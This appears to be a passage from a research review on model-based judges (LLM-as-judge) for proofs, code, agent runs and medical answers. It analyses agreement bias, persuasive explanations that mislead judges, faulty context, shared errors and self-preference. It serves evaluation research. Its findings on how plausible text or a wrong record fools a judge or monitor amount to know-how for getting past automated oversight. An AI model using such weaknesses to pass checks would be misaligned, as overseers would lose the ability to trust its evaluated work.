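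Other proof judges overrate proofs about as often as they underrate them. ProofGrader, a grading system built on OpenAI's o3, overrated 10.8% of proofs by more than one point and underrated 12.2% by the same margin, according to *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025). When it gave too much credit, it had often mistaken a fatal gap for a missing justification or accepted a sophisticated framework that was wrong.

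*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested three inexpensive open models as judges, giving them a candidate proof, a correct proof and the human graders' rubric. On 1,000 graded proofs, a majority vote of the three accepted 91.2% of the good proofs. When all three had to approve, 85.5% of the accepted proofs were good, so roughly one approval in seven was a mistake. On a sample of 200, two of the three models matched the human pass-or-fail decisions about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at a small fraction of the cost.

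### Judges that reject correct code

The clearest contrary evidence comes from code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* used one correct and one buggy solution for each of more than 700 programming tasks. Five models read the requirement and one solution, then judged whether the code met the requirement without running it. The table shows their rates on two of the three task collections when they had to answer only "yes" or "no".

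| Judge | HumanEval TPR | HumanEval TNR | MBPP TPR | MBPP TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 98% | 64% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74% | 91% | 65% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 98% | 42% | 93% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 64% | 93% | 39% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 83% | 25% | 96% |

Every judge here leans toward rejection. Poor discrimination doesn't explain this for GPT-4o, which separates right answers from wrong ones well on HumanEval ($d'$ = 2.61, far above any in the agent study) but still favors rejection ($c$ = +0.67).

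GPT-4o became even stricter with a longer prompt that asked for a verdict and then, if the verdict was "no", for an explanation and a corrected program. Its false rejection rate rose from 26% to 73% on HumanEval and from 36% to 88% on MBPP. On MBPP, it rejected 451 correct programs, up from 184, while its false acceptances fell from 19 to almost none. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejection rate rose much less, from 26% to 36% on HumanEval.

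The researchers sorted 4,190 false rejections by the reason the judge gave. In 48%, the judge claimed a flaw in the program's logic, often without giving an input on which it would fail. The judge cited a requirement that the task did not contain in 14%, claimed a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" where "at most" belonged) in 13%, and misread the requirement in 12%. The judges rarely complained about style.

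On the third collection, QuixBugs, however, Gemini 2.0 Flash did not clearly lean toward accepting or rejecting answers. Its false acceptance rate was 22.5% and its false rejection rate was 25% under the short prompt. For Mistral Small, both rates were 40%.

Part of the strictness may come from the tasks. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* treats the benchmarks' solutions as correct, but a short task description can lead a reader to expect something else. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) traces 27% of the judgment failures it examined to ambiguous requirements, and 19% of false rejections to a misunderstanding of the code. In a few cases the judge was right, and the tests had passed a faulty program.

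The same paper found that judges underestimated code written by humans, with an average bias of −0.37, and overestimated code written by models. Humans wrote most of the solutions in these benchmarks, while models produced the candidates in the agent, feedback and proof studies. That difference could explain some of the reversal, but it doesn't explain why a longer prompt increases it.

### Judges that reject successful agents

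Judges are not always lenient on agent runs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on 292 web runs from AgentRewardBench, of which 32% were successful. The judges saw the agent's actions, shortened versions of its reasoning and a text outline of the final page, but no screenshots. The language models that wrote out their judgments had a precision of 77–89% and a TPR of only 35–65%. At that success rate, these figures imply a TNR of at least 91%. Kev-4B, a small model specialised in quick decisions, was more lenient on the same runs, with a TPR of 88% and a TNR of about 78%.

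The missing screenshots may explain why these judges rejected so much when those of Andrade and colleagues accepted so much. A judge that can't see the result of an action may conclude that the agent never achieved it. It may also matter that the judges gave a probability of success instead of choosing a label, with 0.5 or higher counting as acceptance. The collection also contains weak agents, whose successful runs may look less convincing. Nobody has tested these explanations against one another.

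Judges built for computer use can also be strict on this collection. In *SeekJudge* (2026), the existing judge CUAJudge accepts 54% of the successful runs. SeekJudge's own trained 9-billion-parameter judge accepts 70% at the same false acceptance rate, so it is better at telling successful runs from failed ones.

A judge's error rate also depends on what it has to look for. *ScopeBench* (2026) used a judge to detect agents that exceeded the limits of their assignment. In 100 labelled runs, the judge found all 57 violations that five human annotators agreed on, but it cleared only 17 of the 26 runs that a majority of annotators considered acceptable. Eight of its nine false alarms were runs that one or two annotators had also flagged, so much of this strictness reflects disagreement about the rules.

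*trajectory-judge* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which an 8-billion-parameter judge that checked each step of a run flagged every run where the agent had used the wrong tool, but also every clean run. A 14-billion-parameter judge doing the same job flagged all the wrong-tool runs and none of the clean ones. A third judge, which looked only at the outcome, barely distinguished the two, flagging 34% of the wrong-tool runs and 33% of the clean ones, though it caught 74% of the runs in which the agent skipped a required check.

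Agreement bias can nearly disappear when the judge's question is narrow enough. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash checked an agent's output against one specific criterion at a time. It was given a log of the changes the agent had made, but not the trajectory. Over 747 criteria, it wrongly accepted 1.3% of the unmet ones and wrongly rejected 1.9% of the met ones.

### How general the lean is, and whether stronger models show less

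Model-based judges often lean toward acceptance, but a given model may not do so in every setting. In the study by Andrade and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 accepted 96% of successful agent runs and rejected only 42% of failed ones. As a code reviewer, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 74% of the correct HumanEval programs and rejected 91% of the buggy ones.

The lenient results mostly come from long or plausible candidate answers where the judge has to notice something missing or subtly false. The strict results come from cases where the prompt directs the judge's attention to faults, the requirement is vague, or the judge lacks some of the evidence. This pattern is an interpretation, because the studies differ in many ways. A proper test would give the same judges both kinds of task and change one factor at a time.

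On tasks where judges are lenient, stronger models usually accept fewer wrong answers. GPT-5 had the highest TNR in the agent study, and Claude Opus 4.5 inflated proof scores by half as much as Llama 4 Maverick. In *OSReward*, Sun and colleagues found that a few of the strongest judges were close to balanced. But much of the improvement can come from a stricter threshold, which doesn't help where judges already reject too many correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, rejected 58.5% of the correct MBPP programs under the short prompt, while the older GPT-4o rejected 35.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also accepted slightly more of the buggy programs.

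Newer models still tend to err in one direction. In the medical study described earlier, nearly all of GPT-5.5's errors were lenient. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compared two GPT-6 judges with GPT-5.5 and o3 at finding the step where an agent's run went wrong. The four judges fell into two groups. One tended to blame an early step and flag harmless decoys, while the other tended to blame a late step or report no mistake at all.

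The strongest evidence that capability does not stop judges from accepting wrong answers comes from *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026). The researchers asked four judges to check answers that cited internet standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. Each judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old standard and its replacement. In one condition, it also saw a line from an official-looking record that wrongly listed the old standard as still in force, because the researchers had deleted the entry for its replacement. A rejection counted only if the judge named the replacement as the reason.

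| Judge | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone | Caught with the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Given only the texts, the two best judges caught almost all the wrong answers. They also accepted nearly all the answers that cited the same old documents for a date before the replacement existed, so they weren't rejecting answers just for citing old documents. One wrong line in the prompt moved Gemini 3.1 Pro from the top of the table to nearly the bottom. In most of the misses, the judge raised no objection at all, even though it was given both the old document and its replacement.

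## Why a judge leans toward approval: reasoning, training and prompt

The judges that accepted outdated citations had the information they needed. Researchers have offered three explanations for errors like this. The candidate answer may steer the judge's reasoning, training on human approval may make models more likely to agree, or the prompt may set too low a standard for approval. All three can be true at once. The evidence is strongest for the prompt and weakest for training.

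### Reasoning that defends the candidate

A language model writes its verdict one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the candidate. If the candidate suggests that the job is done, it is natural for the model to defend that conclusion and then give a favourable verdict. Andrade and colleagues describe a judge that approved an agent's answer, with reasons, even though nothing in the trajectory supported the answer.

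*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* isolates part of this mechanism. The researchers showed 14 judges an image, a question about it and an answer, then repeated the test with only an explanation added. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the explanations, supporting wrong answers as readily as right ones.

When a short explanation was attached to each answer, the share of right answers the judges accepted rose from 77% to 87% on average, and the share of wrong answers they rejected fell from 42% to 30%. The explanations made the judges more willing to accept answers, moving the criterion 0.39 toward acceptance, but did not clearly improve or worsen their ability to tell right from wrong. Judges accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation came with them.

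The judges were reacting to what the explanations said. Generic text that supported no particular answer moved them slightly toward rejection, and an explanation taken from a different question moved all 14 strongly toward rejection. Lack of knowledge did not fully explain their mistakes. On 70 easy questions, the judges gave the right answer themselves 93% of the time, yet they rejected 77% of wrong answers that came with a persuasive argument, down from 84% without one.

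The effect was much larger in the eight open models, which rejected about 20 points fewer wrong answers. Four of the six proprietary models rejected 4 to 13 points fewer, while the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more. The judges also leaned toward acceptance before they saw any explanation, so persuasive text can't be the only cause, though it can add to the lean.

A judge's own reasoning could have a similar effect if it starts from a favourable first impression. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) studied this in ordinary question answering. The researchers took three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how likely each was to choose each answer to a multiple-choice question without reasoning first. They treated these probabilities as the model's initial belief, which was strong if one answer was much more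 likely than the others. Then they had the model reason before answering.

A detailed analysis of Mistral-7B on common-sense questions found that stronger initial beliefs were associated with shorter reasoning, with a larger share explaining the favoured answer and less ruling out the others. The model also tended to keep its first answer, even when it had been confident and wrong. Reasoning slightly lowered its accuracy on these questions, from 71% to 69%, but raised its accuracy on algebra problems from 22% to 34%, perhaps because reasoning about algebra depends less on the initial belief.

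These are correlations, and no model in the study was judging work. Applying the result to judges requires assuming that reading a candidate answer creates an initial belief in its favour.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges that chose the better of two summaries. In most of the tests, both summaries were paraphrases of the same content, written by the same model. The researchers changed only the labels, which attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older summarising software. In one condition, the judges decided with the labels swapped and were then shown the correct ones. They changed 76–85% of their verdicts, although the summaries were the same.

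That figure probably overstates the influence of the labels. No condition had the judge decide again without new labels, so some of the changes may come from being asked twice. The swapped labels alone also produced almost no net movement toward the summary they favoured.

The same study reports that judges heavily rewrote their explanations when the labels changed, even if the verdict stayed the same. The average distance between the old and new explanations was 0.75–0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is hard to take at face value because, by the paper's formula, it means the numerical representations of the two texts pointed in largely opposite directions, which would be odd for two explanations of the same choice. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, the distance was only 0.14–0.18.

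A test of tone is easier to interpret. The researchers rewrote one summary to sound more confident without changing its facts. This moved 4–11% of verdicts toward the rewritten summary, and about half to two thirds of the explanations used language that matched its confident tone. Having the judge reason through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency raised the shift to 8–14%. Having it write notes with quotations before scoring cut the shift to 2% or less, but these judges also called most near-identical summaries a tie, which left fewer verdicts to move.

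This evidence shows that judges can produce reasons for a conclusion that something else suggested, but not that writing the reasons causes the lean toward approval. If writing them did cause it, a judge that gave its verdict without reasoning should be less lenient, but Andrade and colleagues found that it was more lenient. The table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, on the web and desktop runs described earlier.

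| How the judge worked | Web TPR | Web TNR | Desktop TPR | Desktop TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict without written reasoning | 91% | 44% | 97% | 60% |
| Written reasoning | 90% | 47% | 97% | 63% |
| Written reasoning, majority vote | 92% | 48% | 97% | 62% |
| Extended reasoning mode | 90% | 55% | 95% | 73% |
| Extended reasoning mode, majority vote | 91% | 55% | 95% | 71% |

Written reasoning raised the TNR by three points in both settings, and the extended mode raised it by another eight to ten. So the judge was already lenient without written reasoning, and when it did reason, it corrected a few of its errors and justified the rest. Asking for a description of success hardly helped when the judge gave it in the same response as its verdict (a web TNR of 49%), but helped much more in a separate step, before the judge saw the trajectory. That difference fits the idea that the trajectory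 influences whatever the judge writes after reading it.

The prompt format may have added to the effect. Andrade and colleagues laid out each trajectory as a conversation, with the screenshots as the user's messages and the agent's actions as the assistant's replies. The judge was the assistant, so the actions looked like its own earlier turns. But an older prompt that listed the actions as plain text still had a TPR of 83% and a TNR of 53% on web tasks, so the format can't explain the whole lean toward approval. It may not explain any of it, because the older prompt also included a rubric and showed only the last screenshot.

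### Training on human approval

Most chat models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's responses, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. If people tend to prefer responses that agree with them, the model learns to agree. Research on sycophancy has described this behavior in conversation, and *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) notes that models trained this way often go along with users' false beliefs.

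Andrade and colleagues suggest that the same training causes agreement bias. Drawing on sycophancy research by Sharma and colleagues, they argue that a model may fail to distinguish what is true from what satisfies a human rater. They also suggest a cause in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A model may learn something at that stage but later fail to use it, depending on how the information reaches it. Andrade and colleagues did not test either explanation.

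Agreement bias is quite different from sycophancy, because no user had given the web judges an opinion to agree with. Training could explain their verdicts only if it created a broader habit of saying yes. People have this habit too, and survey researchers call it acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Researchers have therefore used questionnaires to look for it in models.

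Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave three models a 50-item personality test that contains opposed statements, such as "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". The models often agreed with both. The researchers measured this tendency by taking the average agreement with statements worded in one direction and subtracting the agreement implied by statements worded in the other. A consistent respondent scores about 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything scores 4. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5, far above nearly all of about a million human respondents. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of the humans, but the difference was not statistically significant.

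*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reached a different conclusion with five newer models and questions about legal texts. Braun first asked the models to choose between two options, such as whether a clause was "valid" or "void". Then he turned the first option into a question: "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, the models said "no" more often than they had chosen the second option, and all but one did so even when "no" meant the clause was valid. Braun concluded that the models lean toward the word "no". He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

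His counts can also be read another way. "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" are opposites, so a consistent model should answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other, and half of its answers should be "yes". The last column below gives the actual share of "yes" answers for the English questions.

| Model | Chose the first of two options | Said "yes" across the opposed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 63% |
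| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 49% |

By this measure, four of the five models leaned toward "yes", much like the models of 2023. Three of them had also chosen the first option at least 80% of the time in the two-option format, so the rise in "no" answers may partly reflect the loss of a preference for the first option. But the "disagree" question is awkward, and some of the extra "yes" answers may come from models misreading it.

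The broadest test found no lean toward "yes" or "no" that all models shared. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about simple inferences, such as whether somebody who will probably be at a party might be there. They turned the models' reasoning off or set it to the lowest level available. They then compared each model's accuracy on questions where "yes" was right with its accuracy on questions where "no" was right. Fifteen models leaned toward "yes" and 14 toward "no".

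The direction of the lean varied even within the Qwen3 family. The 0.6-billion-parameter model leaned heavily toward "yes" (+0.84), the 4-billion model toward "no" (−0.57), the 8-billion model toward "yes" (+0.28) and the 14-billion model toward "no" (−0.39). Of the nine models that did better than chance on both kinds of question, seven leaned toward "no". If training on human approval created a general habit of saying yes, the more capable chat models should show it, but most of them didn't here.

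Some apparent agreement comes from the ambiguity of "yes" as an answer to a negative question in English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 24% of questions that began "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", but to 85% of those that began "Is it not correct" or "Is it not valid". Hasan and colleagues scored the two wordings the same way, although many people would answer "yes" to "Is it not correct that she'll be there?" to mean that she will.

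The most direct evidence about training comes from a 2024 study of nine models by Tjuatja and colleagues, which Hasan and colleagues summarise. It found that RLHF made models less sensitive to the question wordings that bias people and more sensitive to harmless changes. That counts against the idea that RLHF simply makes models acquiescent, but the study used survey questions, and Braun points out that only 176 of them concerned acquiescence.

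A bias toward "yes" is only loosely related to approving bad work, because its effect depends on the question. A judge with this bias would accept too many runs when asked "Is this run successful?" and reject too many when asked "Does this run contain an error?" Asking both questions about the same runs would show whether the judge leans toward the word "yes" or toward approval. The code reviewers described earlier were also trained with RLHF, yet they rejected much of the correct code, so RLHF can't be enough by itself to make a judge lean toward approval, though it may contribute. Measuring its contribution would require testing the same model as a judge before and after RLHF, which none of these studies did.

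### Examples that teach the judge to accept

Judge prompts often include a few sample answers, each with its correct verdict. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, varied the mix of verdicts in such examples. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, checked a model's answers to questions about videos against reference answers. Its prompt contained four examples, of which one, two or three had the verdict "accept". It judged the same 200 answers in every condition.

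Two people labelled the same answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. By these labels, 56.5% of the answers in the first dataset should have been accepted. The TPR and TNR in the table are calculated from the error counts in the paper.

| "Accept" verdicts among the four examples | Share of answers accepted | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 73% | 62% |
| Two (first set) | 55.5% | 63% | 54% |
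| Two (second set) | 55.0% | 68% | 62% |
| Three | 86.0% | 94% | 24% |

With three accepting examples, the judge's acceptance rate was nearly 30 points above the human standard's, and it made 66 false acceptances against 7 false rejections. With three rejecting examples, its acceptance rate stayed close to the human standard's and its errors were almost evenly split. The pattern was the same on a second dataset, where the TNR was 29% with three accepting examples and 52–58% with the other example sets. The judge's discrimination was about the same with one accepting example as with three ($d'$ of 0.93 and 0.84), but its criterion moved from −0.16, which is roughly balanced, to −1.12, which is about as lenient as the judges of student feedback.

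Ahmad and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the judge's initial lean toward approval. Examples that accept an answer reinforce this lean, while examples that reject one must first cancel it. But their figures show little sign of the lean. With balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the human standard on the first dataset. On the second, it was two points below the standard with one set of examples and 2.5 points above it with the other. They present the explanation as an interpretation because they did not record how strongly the judge favoured each verdict.

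The evidence for the asymmetry also comes from a single set of accepting examples, which had a different mix of question types from the other sets. The researchers argue that this difference is unlikely to matter much, because accuracy varied by only about nine points between question types. They tested one small judge, and a stronger skew toward rejection might still have made it stricter.

The practical risk is real even if the explanation is wrong. Prompt writers tend to pick good answers as examples, so an ordinary set of examples may unintentionally lean toward acceptance. But skewed examples can't explain the web and desktop results, because the judges there saw no sample verdicts.

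### The question and the rating scale

The wording of the question can matter as much as the examples. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges rated explanations of why a system had denied someone's request. A single prompt asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the stated reasons were true and whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved. The judges gave 84–89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 on whether the reasons were true.

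The researchers then measured how well each rating separated explanations whose advice would work from those whose advice would fail. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen explanation with working advice gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen one with failing advice, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The rating for true reasons scored only 0.56–0.62. The rating for whether the change would work scored 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.92 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.67 for Qwen3.8 27B.

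The second question has an advantage in this comparison because it asks directly about what the researchers measured. But the ratings for true reasons were also almost useless for telling whether an explanation gave the system's real reasons (0.54–0.56). GPT-6 Luna could evidently work out what would happen if the facts changed, but a general question about correctness didn't get it to do so.

Andrade and colleagues tested 28 ways of asking for the verdict, including verbal scales, scores from 1 to 10, lists of true-or-false statements, and versions with the options reordered or reworded. The judge's answers clustered at the favourable end almost regardless of format. It rarely chose "uncertain" when offered that option, even in ambiguous cases. Verbal scales gave slightly more balanced results than numbers.

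Two-option scales made the judge's bias toward approval worse. On average, it called about 72% of runs successful under these scales, compared with an expected 57%. With "partial success" available, it called 70% successful and 6% partly successful, so the extra option removed only a little of the excess. Scales with more than three levels brought no further improvement.

The standard prompt gained more from the third option. On web runs, the TNR was 36% with two options and 47% with three, while the TPR stayed at 90%. Since partial success counts as a rejection, the judge could reject an unfinished run without calling it a failure. On desktop runs, the difference was only two points.

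The wording of the labels may explain why a third option helps. "Success" required the agent to have done everything necessary, while "failure" meant that most of its steps were wrong and the work needed major revisions. The two-option version deleted "partial success" and kept these definitions. An agent that finds the right product and puts it in the cart but never pays fits neither definition. A judge that has to choose between them may well pick "success", because most of the steps were right. A two-option scale that defined failure as anything short of completion might do better, but the example prompts in the paper don't include one.

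### Why asking again doesn't help

Taking several verdicts from the same judge and going with the majority can correct random slips. It can't correct a lean, and the arithmetic shows why. Suppose each verdict on a failed run is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that most of nine verdicts are right is

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k} p^k (1-p)^{9-k}$$

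On failed web runs, $p$ was 0.48, as reported earlier. A majority of nine votes would then be right 45% of the time and a majority of 101 votes about 34% of the time, so adding votes makes the wrong result more likely.

In the extended reasoning mode, 55% of the sampled verdicts on failed runs were right. A majority of nine independent votes should then be right 62% of the time, but the majority vote left the TNR at 55%, so the votes were evidently not independent. A judge that always catches the same 55 of 100 failures and always misses the other 45 would have a TNR of 55% regardless of the number of votes. Real judges vary more than that, but the results are close to this extreme.

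The repeated verdicts do contain some information that a majority vote discards. A failed run that gets five approvals out of eight is more suspicious than one that gets eight, but a majority vote accepts both. The threshold fitted to the share of "success" votes, described earlier, caught many more failures by using this difference, though it still can't catch a failure that the judge approves every time.

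## Errors the judge shares with the author of the answer

A judge may approve the same failure every time because it would make the same mistake. In one web task that Andrade and colleagues tested, the agent miscounted the elements in an image, and the judge miscounted them too and approved the run. The shared error is enough to explain this verdict without any tendency to agree.

Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more mistakes in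 common, even when they came from different companies.

Suppose that a judge answers each question itself and accepts a candidate only if the two answers match. Then

$$\text{TPR} = P(\text{judge right} \mid \text{candidate right}), \qquad 1 - \text{TNR} = m \cdot P(\text{judge wrong} \mid \text{candidate wrong})$$

where $m$ is the chance that two wrong answers are the same. Say that the solver, the model that wrote the candidates, gets 60 of 100 questions right. The judge gets 57 of those 60 right but only 12 of the other 40, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. If $m = 0.6$, the judge accepts about 17 of the 40 wrong candidates, so its TPR is 95% and its TNR is 58%. If $m$ were one third, its TNR would be 77%.

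This judge has the high TPR and much lower TNR that define agreement bias, even though it works out its own answer without seeing the candidate. When Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the standard, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. Most real judges read the candidate first, so they can lean toward approving it in addition to sharing the solver's mistakes.

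### Telling a shared mistake from a lean

Researchers can separate the two explanations by finding out which questions the judge can answer itself. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| | Judge can answer the question | Judge gets the question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate is wrong** | Lack of ability: reject. Lean: accept. | Lack of ability: accept if the mistake is the same. Lean: accept. |
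| **Candidate is correct** | Both: accept. | Lack of ability: often reject. Lean: accept. |

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, sorted the verdicts of 11 judges into these four groups. Three mostly weaker models had written the candidate answers for 21 tasks, including mathematics, general knowledge and dialogue. Most judges assessed correct answers more accurately than wrong ones, whether or not they had answered the question correctly themselves. They also called too many answers correct, by an average of 11 to 22 percentage points depending on the judge. The excess was 1–7 points on grade-school mathematics and 23–36 points on creative writing.

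Lack of ability alone doesn't predict this pattern. But a judge that accepts a correct answer it couldn't produce itself may just be using information from the solution, so the most informative cases are wrong answers to questions the judge can answer correctly.

The test of persuasive explanations described earlier included easy questions that the judges could usually answer themselves. Without an explanation attached, the judges rejected 84% of wrong answers to these questions, twice their overall rate. Lack of ability may therefore explain much of their false acceptance, although wrong answers to easy questions may also be more obvious. It can't explain all of it, because the judges still accepted 16% of the wrong answers to these easy questions.

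### Judging one's own family

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied how the relationship between solver and judge affects the verdict. They tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, science and common sense. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family (such as a larger or smaller Llama 3), and those of models from other families.

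The main comparison used 21 models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Models that were better at solving problems tended to give more accurate verdicts. But they were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, and slightly less likely to accept those from other families.

The researchers then used numerical representations of the text to measure how similar 12 models' solutions were, across 24 within-family and 108 cross-family pairings. In both groups, judges accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. A second measure, based on the probability one model assigned to another's text, showed the same trend.

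This correlation may reflect more than shared mistakes. The similarity score averages over all problems, including those that both models solve, so two strong models may look alike because both are often right. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) also found in *Variation in Verification* that strong solvers make mistakes that are harder for judges to catch. Both effects could raise false acceptance among similar models, and the second could also explain why strong models judge themselves badly.

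In the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, training for reasoning made models better at solving problems but more likely to accept their own wrong answers. They also became better at judging answers from other model families, so the gap between how well they judged their own answers and those of other families widened.

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from judging themselves because they already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A wrong answer that survives such a check is likely to survive a second one. When Qwen3 and DeepSeek models judged their own answers, keeping only those they accepted would hardly have raised their accuracy. The researchers call this increase in accuracy verifier gain.

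Judging helped more with Sudoku, logic and mathematics than with factual questions. A judge can check a completed Sudoku grid by applying the rules, even if it couldn't have solved the puzzle. But checking a fact usually requires the knowledge that the solver lacked.

### Medical images

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models, three of them specialised in medicine, on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions, then judged its own answers in a fresh session. The models accepted 68–76% of their own wrong answers, depending on the dataset. Another model had labelled the answers right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers, and an expert who checked 100 of these labels agreed with 98.

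The odds of a judging error were about 56 times higher when the candidate was wrong. (The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$.) An earlier version of the paper interpreted a nearly identical figure as evidence that the judge inherits the solver's blind spots. But every judging error on a wrong candidate is a false acceptance, and every error on a correct one is a false rejection, so the figure is really

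$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{(1-\text{TNR})/\text{TNR}}{(1-\text{TPR})/\text{TPR}}$$

The lenient judge from the section on measurement, with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, has an odds ratio of 72 no matter who wrote the candidate answers. The ratio therefore measures the tendency to accept answers, as the current version of the paper notes, and is not evidence of shared mistakes. The paper's ratio is also statistically adjusted, so it may not match one calculated from the raw rates.

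A better test compares how often a judge accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts those of other models. Jin and colleagues had all six models judge the same 20,394 wrong answers without being told who had written them. They adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how readily judges accepted each solver's mistakes. All six judges were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers, with odds ratios from 2.3 to 8.5. A judge that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 78% of its own at the lowest ratio and 93% at the highest.

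This could still be ordinary self-preference, so the researchers also tested 1,200 answers, half of them correct. The judges favoured their own correct answers too, but on average the preference was 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 2 to 12 points).

The models varied widely around that average. Three of the six showed a clearly stronger preference for their own wrong answers. MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio in the larger test, was among the three that did not. When the researchers measured the difference with odds ratios instead of percentage points, it was not statistically significant for any single model after correction for multiple tests. There is strong evidence that these models favour their own answers, but weaker evidence that they especially favour their own mistakes.

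The researchers also had the models answer the questions again without seeing their earlier answers. Of the 1,503 answers that had been wrong, only 8% were right this time, and 76% repeated the same error or were compatible with it. This is more direct evidence that the models lacked ability, because they made these mistakes with no candidate answer to agree with.

The judges often failed even when they had the information they needed. In another experiment, five of the models judged claims about where a marked region lay in an image, such as left or right of the centre. Half of the claims were true. The judges gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts without help, 44% when the prompt included an accurate but irrelevant coordinate, and 57% when it included the coordinate that settled the question. Some of the failures with the deciding coordinate were unreadable outputs rather than wrong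 verdicts.

The proposed repair, MirageCheck, gives accepted answers a second check:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the candidate.
2. It compares the two answers without seeing the image, and writes a neutral question about the visual difference between them.
3. In a fresh session, it sees the image and this question, but neither answer, and records what it observes.
4. It chooses the answer that best fits the observation, without knowing which was the original candidate. The acceptance stands only if it chooses the candidate.

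In a preliminary test, the check withdrew 24% of the false acceptances and 12% of the correct ones. The judges in the study's diagnostic sample had accepted about 70% of wrong answers and 81% of correct ones, so these shares would fall to about 53% and 72%. That would modestly improve discrimination, but the judges would still accept more than half of the wrong answers. The method also depends on finding a rival answer, which a model often can't supply if it keeps making the same mistake.

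### Strong solvers and weak judges

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers to 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers rated each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

Judges accepted fewer correct answers on harder problems, but the share of wrong answers they rejected (TNR) did not consistently rise or fall. The researchers suggest that judges often work out their own solution and compare the answer with it, and that this solution is more likely to be wrong on hard problems. This would explain why judges rejected more correct answers. But if judges simply compared answers, they would also accept more wrong ones on hard problems, unless wrong answers to those problems are more varied.

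The solver's strength mainly affected how often judges rejected wrong answers (the TNR). In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed this pattern, so the two Qwen models' shared family can't be the only cause. Wrong solutions from weak solvers often contradicted themselves, whereas strong solvers tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

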